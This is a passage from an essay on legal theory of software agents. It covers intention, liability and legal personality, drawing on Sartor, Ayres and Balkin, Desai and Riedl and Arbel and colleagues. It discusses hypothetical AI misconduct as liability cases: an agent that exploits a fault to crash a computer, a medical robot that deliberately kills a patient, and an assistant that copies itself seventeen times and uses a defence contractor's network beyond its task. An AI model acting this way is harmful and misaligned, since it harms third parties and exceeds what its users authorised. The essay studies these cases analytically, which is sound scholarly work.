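A court might not have to look inside the agents to tell them apart. Even under the interpretive account, it must treat two systems alike only if they would behave alike in every possible situation, and these two agents would not. If the owner of the receiving computer repaired the fault, the buying agent would still send its offer, but the sabotaging agent would have no reason to. An investigator with a working copy of the agent could test this. The agent's other conduct might also reveal its purpose, for example if it had sent the same offer to several computers with the same fault and never paid for anything. So this case is less of a problem than one might expect for Sartor's claim that lawyers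 need not choose between the interpretive and realist accounts. The counterparty's own impression, which often settles a contract dispute, would not help here, because both agents look like buyers to the counterparty.

Such evidence may be gone by the time anyone investigates, and Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, say that companies will need to keep logs in case of litigation. An agent built on a language model may also leave a "chain of thought", text that the model produces as it works through a problem step by step. Desai and Riedl warn that this text may not reflect how the model arrived at its action, so a log in which the agent wrote that it wanted to buy the goods would be evidence for the user, but not conclusive.

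The victim may not have to prove an intention, because Sartor's rule covers damage that the agent foresaw. It is enough that the agent knew about the fault and could work out what its message would do. Lagioia and Sartor think that awareness is easier to prove than intention, because it concerns present or past facts rather than future plans. If the log recorded that the agent had downloaded a description of the fault an hour before it sent the message, the user would find it hard to deny that the agent knew about it. The victim could not replace this evidence with the presumption that people intend the foreseeable results of their acts, because an agent that knew nothing of the fault could not have foreseen the crash.

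### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would avoid most of this inquiry. They worry that rules that depend on intention might leave nobody liable for the harm programs cause. They think courts that ascribe an intention to a program should presume that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require a person to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had behaved reasonably.

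Ayres and Balkin give the example of a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training material, filtering the output and testing for risks, much as a court does with a defectively designed product.

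Sartor objects to separate rules for people and programs, but Ayres and Balkin have a good answer. They argue that the law considers people's state of mind partly to protect their liberty. If people could be sued for honest mistakes, they would hold back some things worth saying, whereas a program has no liberty to protect. This answer is less convincing when a person acts through a program, because the stricter rule for programs then burdens that person.

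Their presumption does not resolve the crash cases by itself. A crash is a foreseeable consequence of offering 75 euros only if one takes into account what the agent knew about the fault. If a court ignored this knowledge, it would excuse both users, as the rule about normal effects does. To consider it, the court would have to ask about the agent's beliefs, which is close to Sartor's approach.

Ayres and Balkin could instead ask whether a reasonable designer would have prevented the agent from exploiting faults in other people's computers. This test would often give the same result as Sartor's rule more easily. The designer might reply that nobody could have foreseen this chain of events, but *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers should not escape liability just because the path to the harm was novel, complex or obscure.

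The proposals can give different results when the designer and the user both took every reasonable precaution and the agent attacked anyway. Under a negligence rule the victim would get nothing, while Sartor would make the user pay. Ayres and Balkin could reach the same result as Sartor, since they also allow for strict liability and mention an employer's liability as a model. But they would then have to distinguish the attack from the innocent offer, and the obvious difference is what the two agents knew and wanted.

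Gervais and Nay keep the concept of intention but apply it differently for different purposes. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, and apply them to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider.

Desai and Riedl object to any talk of software intentions. They criticise Ayres and Balkin for presuming them, but acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin ultimately place responsibility on people. The law of agency assumes that an agent has consented to act for someone else and that the agent worries about penalties, and neither is true of software. Desai and Riedl fear that treating software like a person will lead to legal personality for programs and let companies avoid liability. Air Canada tried to avoid liability in a similar way in a case decided in 2024, after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that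 a discount was available. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this.

Sartor's rule has the opposite effect in the crash case, where finding an intention in the agent makes the user liable for damage they would otherwise not have to pay for. Desai and Riedl put more trust in engineering. An online seller controls what visiting agents can do through its application programming interface (API), the channel other programs use to communicate with its own. This control prevents many kinds of misconduct, but it might not stop the sabotaging agent, because the agent's message is the kind that the API is meant to receive.

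### Crimes that no person intended

Lagioia and Sartor extended the idea to criminal law with a similar pair of cases. In both, a medical robot gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. In the first case, the robot followed the usual protocol and did not know about the allergy. In the second, it knew and gave the drug to kill the patient, perhaps to save the cost of an expensive treatment. Lagioia and Sartor think the deliberate killing may need a different legal response, partly because preventing it takes different measures. Preventing accidents requires developers to restrict the robot or make it better at foreseeing side effects, whereas preventing deliberate killings only requires them to stop it from adopting such plans. This may still be difficult if the robot learned its behaviour from data.

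Lagioia and Sartor's real example is the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that a group of artists sent to a dark-web market in 2014. Each week it bought one item at random, with a budget of $100 in bitcoin. Its purchases included fake designer jeans, a set of master keys and ten ecstasy pills. Swiss prosecutors seized the bot and the pills, but later returned the bot and dropped the case because of the public interest in the questions the artwork raised. Because the bot shopped at random, the case is a better example of carelessness by its owners, who put no limits on what it could buy, than of criminal intention. But Lagioia and Sartor also consider a version in which the bot knowingly buys drugs and its owners neither intended this nor took an unreasonable risk. In that version no human has committed a crime, and the law cannot punish the bot unless it recognises the bot as a person for that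 purpose.

Making users pay compensation does not fully solve this problem. There is no loss to compensate when a bot buys drugs or when an attack fails. If the owner of the receiving computer had repaired the fault the day before, the sabotaging agent's user would owe nothing. Users might also profit overall from attacks that were rarely detected. Lagioia and Sartor therefore suggest broadening the concept of recklessness, so that people who knowingly risk their system committing a certain kind of crime are guilty of the crime it commits. They would also encourage or require developers to use a "normative architecture", in which a system represents legal rules and takes them into account when it plans. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, likewise want developers to design AI agents that obey human laws. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* reports that no major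 EU initiative has yet adapted criminal liability to AI.

Lagioia and Sartor also discuss punishing AI systems directly, but call the idea "unneeded, outlandish, and merely speculative" in present circumstances. They suggest that the state could fine the user, who would then deduct the fine from the money that the agent was trying to maximise. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, classes Lagioia and Sartor as "Moderates" in this debate, unlike "Expansionists" such as Gabriel Hallevy.

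Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, take this further with the example of a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. Since the state could not legitimately punish anyone, they give up on blame and propose a separate system of deterrence for agents that weigh sanctions against gains. Desai and Riedl doubt that software can respond to penalties as people do, and warn against mistaking the negative feedback a system receives in training for pain. But an agent could be deterred in this way without feeling pain, as long as it included the expected fine in its calculations and changed its plans accordingly. A program built to maximise profit might do this more reliably than a language model that has merely been told to make money.

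## The trading program with its own money: intentions without legal personality

In the cases so far, the user keeps the goods and pays the debts, as the UNCITRAL Model Law also assumes. Sartor also asks whether a software agent could own money and owe debts itself, which would make it a legal person. He distinguishes three capacities:

- having rights and duties of one's own;
- creating rights and duties for oneself by one's intentional acts, for example by signing a contract; and
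- creating rights and duties for somebody else by one's intentional acts.

A legal person can own things, owe debts and take on new ones. Binding somebody else is a separate capacity, which that person usually has to delegate. An ordinary adult is a legal person but can't sell a neighbour's car. The jewellery agent, by contrast, can bind the dealer, who delegated such sales to it, but owns and owes nothing. Sartor can therefore say that the agent intended to sell the ring without making it a party to the sale.

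Something with no capacity to contract for itself may still be able to contract for somebody else. Chopra and White (2004), in *Artificial Agents*, give the example of Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but could make contracts for their masters. Similarly, English and American law lets children who cannot make a contract for themselves make one for an adult. But the law of agency also requires agents to understand what they are doing, and Chopra and White think it would have to relax this rule for programs. Sartor's account of intention suggests how. For him, a program makes an offer if one can explain its message by assuming that it intends to create a contract and believes that the message will do so.

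### A fund of electronic money

Sartor imagines an agent that trades in its own name, buying commodities online and reselling them at a higher price. The user gives it an initial sum of electronic money. The agent owns what it buys until it transfers the goods to the user or sells them to somebody else. Counterparties don't know who the user is, so they need to know how much money the agent has before they deal with it.

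Suppose the user puts in 10,000 euros and the agent ends up owing 25,000. With partial personality, the creditors first sue the agent and take the 10,000 euros, then try to find the user and collect the rest. With full personality, the agent's assets are completely separate from the user's, so the user loses 10,000 euros at most and the creditors lose 15,000.

The two versions may not differ much in practice. The agent traded without naming its user, so creditors who can't identify the user will get only the fund under either version. The partial version protects them only if somebody keeps a record of each agent's user.

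Full personality would reassure users, because they would know the most they could lose. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, add that it could also help victims. Misleading data may cause even a sound and carefully used AI system to lose other people's money in online trading. If it seems unfair to make the user or the producer pay, the victims could still claim against a separate fund.

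However, even if the agent has legal personality, somebody has to pay into its fund, and if they pay in too little, victims may be hardly better off than if nobody were liable. Traders can check the fund and refuse to deal with an agent that has too little, but a person whose computer the agent crashes has no such opportunity, so lawmakers would probably have to set a minimum fund or require insurance.

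Sartor raises other difficulties. An agent has no home address where it can be sued. Its user can delete it or store it on a device that nobody else can reach. If it splits into its component modules or copies itself, it is unclear which of them owes the debt. A dishonest user could also take the money back out of the fund, perhaps through a sham sale to the agent, and leave the agent bankrupt.

As remedies, Sartor suggests that the law could treat the address of the bank that holds the fund as the agent's domicile, attribute to the agent any act that carries its digital signature, and impose special controls on agents with personality. The signature deals with copying quite well. If ten identical copies share one signature and one fund, a creditor need not know which of them agreed to a purchase. But the law is then identifying an account and the key that controls it, and it hardly matters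 which program uses the key. The sham sale is harder to prevent, and Sartor doesn't say what the special controls would be.

### A company that trades through software

In 2009 Sartor thought it neither necessary nor advisable to make software agents legal persons, because people could get most of the benefits by setting up a company that trades through the agents. The agents would act in the company's name, and their will would count as the company's will. Creditors would have an address to contact, the company's capital to claim against and the usual remedies if the company defaulted. The people behind the company could stay in the background and limit their losses, at least to some extent.

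This arrangement still gives the agents' intentions a legal role. If no human reviews the trades, the only intention to make a particular purchase is the agent's, and the law has to attribute it to the company. That fits Sartor's view that an organisation made up of people and software can have intentions as a whole.

Company law does not stop owners from emptying a company before its creditors can collect, but courts have long experience of dealing with such owners. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists grounds on which American courts "pierce the veil", that is, hold the owners personally liable. These grounds include giving the company too little capital, mixing its money with the owners' own and using it to hide a fraud.

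Novelli and two colleagues, one of them Sartor, are less satisfied with the company solution than Sartor was in 2009. They say a separate company for every autonomous system might be expensive, inefficient and in some cases heavily taxed. They mention that Italian law allows a company to tie part of its assets to a particular line of business, so a single company could perhaps run several agents, each with its own fund.

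Arbel and colleagues see a different problem. In law, what an ordinary company has done depends on which people had authority to act for it, and Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human. Both the act and the authority are hard to establish when software does the work. In their example, a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later FBI agents arrive, because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one in the logs.

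Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which links each act to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which divides the mass of programs into units that each have stable and coherent goals. They think the law needs thick identification because humans can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do, so the law will sometimes have to deter the agents directly. A penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals.

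They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. So two copies of a program might count as one agent or as two, depending on whether they share their goals. Sartor asked which copy holds the debt, but a court could know that and still not know whom it could deter.

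Arbel and colleagues' solution is an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. A public registry would list its owners and its cryptographic keys. The AI manager would hold a master key and could issue limited permissions, such as allowing one copy to spend up to $100. Any act with valid credentials would count as the A-corp's own. This is close to Sartor's idea of a digital signature, except that the signature belongs to a company whose owners are on record. Wyoming and Tennessee have already gone some way towards this by recognising organisations that govern themselves through a "consensus algorithm".

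The registry would provide thin identification. For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on competition. An AI manager that shares its keys with programs that have different goals risks losing the A-corp's money, and an A-corp without money can't buy the computing power it needs to run. They therefore expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals and to obey the law when breaking it costs too much.

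The prediction that badly organised A-corps would fail before they did serious harm concerns a market that does not exist yet, and badly run human companies can last for years. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. It supports the claim that penalties can influence a model, but it can't show that the prediction is right.

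### Whether personality would shield users

Critics of AI personality mostly worry about who would pay. Desai and Riedl fear that companies would use it to avoid liability. Arbel and colleagues report that the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp makes it easier to find the people responsible, since its owners must register. This answers the worry about anonymity well, but a victim who knows the owner's name may still be unable to reach the owner's other assets.

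By default, Arbel and colleagues would limit the owners' liability to their investment, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. The limit would not protect an owner who ordered the wrongdoing or negligently created a harmful system. They argue that making other owners pay would deter nobody, because those owners had no practical way to prevent the harm. If the limit proved to protect owners too well, they would let courts pierce the veil more readily or legislators abolish the limit.

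The argument covers deterrence but not compensation. Under Sartor's rule for a message that crashes a computer, the user of the sabotaging agent must pay for all the damage, even if the user took every precaution. If the same person had put the agent in an A-corp, they would normally lose only their investment. Sartor's alternative has the same weakness, because the company becomes the agent's user and its owners are normally not personally liable. He presents this limit on liability as an advantage, which is easier to defend for contracts than for the crashed computer.

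### Duties under a marketplace's rules

Sartor also describes a way to give agents duties without changing the law. The operator of an online marketplace could write rules that apply directly to the agents trading there. A rule might require an agent that wins an auction to pay within an hour. The agent would have rights and duties within the marketplace, and could be a full subject of its rules, but would still have no rights or duties under state law.

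The rules could still have legal consequences through the user's contract with the operator. If the agent broke a rule, the user might owe a penalty, which the operator could claim like any other contractual debt. Sartor therefore thinks it is worth designing agents that can adopt and follow norms. Lagioia and Sartor later developed this idea for criminal law in their "normative architecture".

A marketplace can bind only those who have agreed to its rules, so it could do little for a stranger whom the agent harmed elsewhere. A legislature could go further and impose a legal duty on the agents themselves. According to Novelli and colleagues, a single rule giving an entity a right or a duty makes it a legal subject in the most limited sense. An agent could therefore have legal duties without any right to own money or make contracts for itself, and somebody else would have to pay when it failed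 in those duties.

### From trustees to electronic persons

The debate about legal personality for AI is older than Sartor's article. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether it could claim constitutional rights. The trustee resembles the trading agent with its own fund, since a trustee holds property in its own name and owes duties to the people who benefit from it. Solum thought no program of the time had the capacities that would justify a court in taking the question of AI personhood seriously. He also asked what practical difference, or "cash value", there was in philosophical claims that a computer could never really be intelligent.

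Chopra and White report that Solum was unconvinced by arguments that an AI must lack something essential to a person, such as a soul, consciousness or free will. They agree about consciousness, because the law has denied personality to conscious people, including slaves, and has granted it to companies and even ships and temples. They give more weight to whether an agent can receive, hold and pay money and remain solvent, which is also what matters to the creditors of Sartor's trading agent.

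Chopra and White don't think that contracts made by software justify giving it legal personality. In their view, the main advantage would be that a counterparty could sue an agent that exceeded its authority, and people seldom rely on such claims. They expect the law to keep treating programs as tools for some time, and then perhaps to treat them like Roman slaves and eventually as persons. Novelli and colleagues cite Dahiyat for a similarly gradual view, that existing liability rules may be adequate for early agents but not for more autonomous ones.

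In 2006, the legal theorist Gunther Teubner offered a different basis for treating programs as agents. As Sartor describes it, Teubner's account depends on whether something can communicate and on what people in a society presume about it, whereas Sartor's depends on whether it acts purposively. The accounts should give different answers in some cases. A virus can have goals on Sartor's account, but nobody communicates with it. A chatbot that talks fluently but pursues very little would have a stronger claim to be an agent on Teubner's account.

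The idea of personality entered European politics in 2017, when the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robots. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, quotes the report by the Parliament's legal affairs committee, which suggested that the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The committee wanted this examined as one of several solutions. Novelli and colleagues say that the European Commission did not adopt the idea. They explain that existing liability rules and preventive controls can deal with some of the risks, and that each member state decides who counts as a person.

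Novelli and colleagues think the debate over AI personhood is confused because "personality" covers many different bundles of rights and duties. Human beings have the largest bundle, while a company's rights are mainly economic. They don't say which AI systems, if any, should become persons, but they would ask three questions about any proposed status: what qualifies an entity for it, which rights and duties follow, and what justifies the link. For the trading agent, the qualification might be a registered fund, the consequences might be the ability to own goods and be sued, and the reason might be to protect creditors. This status would not give the agent a right to vote or a claim to protection for its own sake.

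The answers may also vary with the technology, the area of law and the country. Even so, Novelli and colleagues think it is time to consider whether legal personality should be part of a comprehensive legal approach to autonomous AI. They are more open to the idea than Sartor was in 2009.

Sartor and Teubner have since written on the subject together, with Novelli and Floridi, in *AI as Legal Persons* (2024). They find that regulators, particularly in the EU, still generally resist legal personality for AI systems, and that courts are unlikely to recognise it without legislation. For a court to do so, they say, the systems would first have to establish their legitimacy in practice by taking part in "socio-digital institutions" over a long period. That condition owes more to Teubner's emphasis on social practice than to Sartor's definitions of belief and goal.
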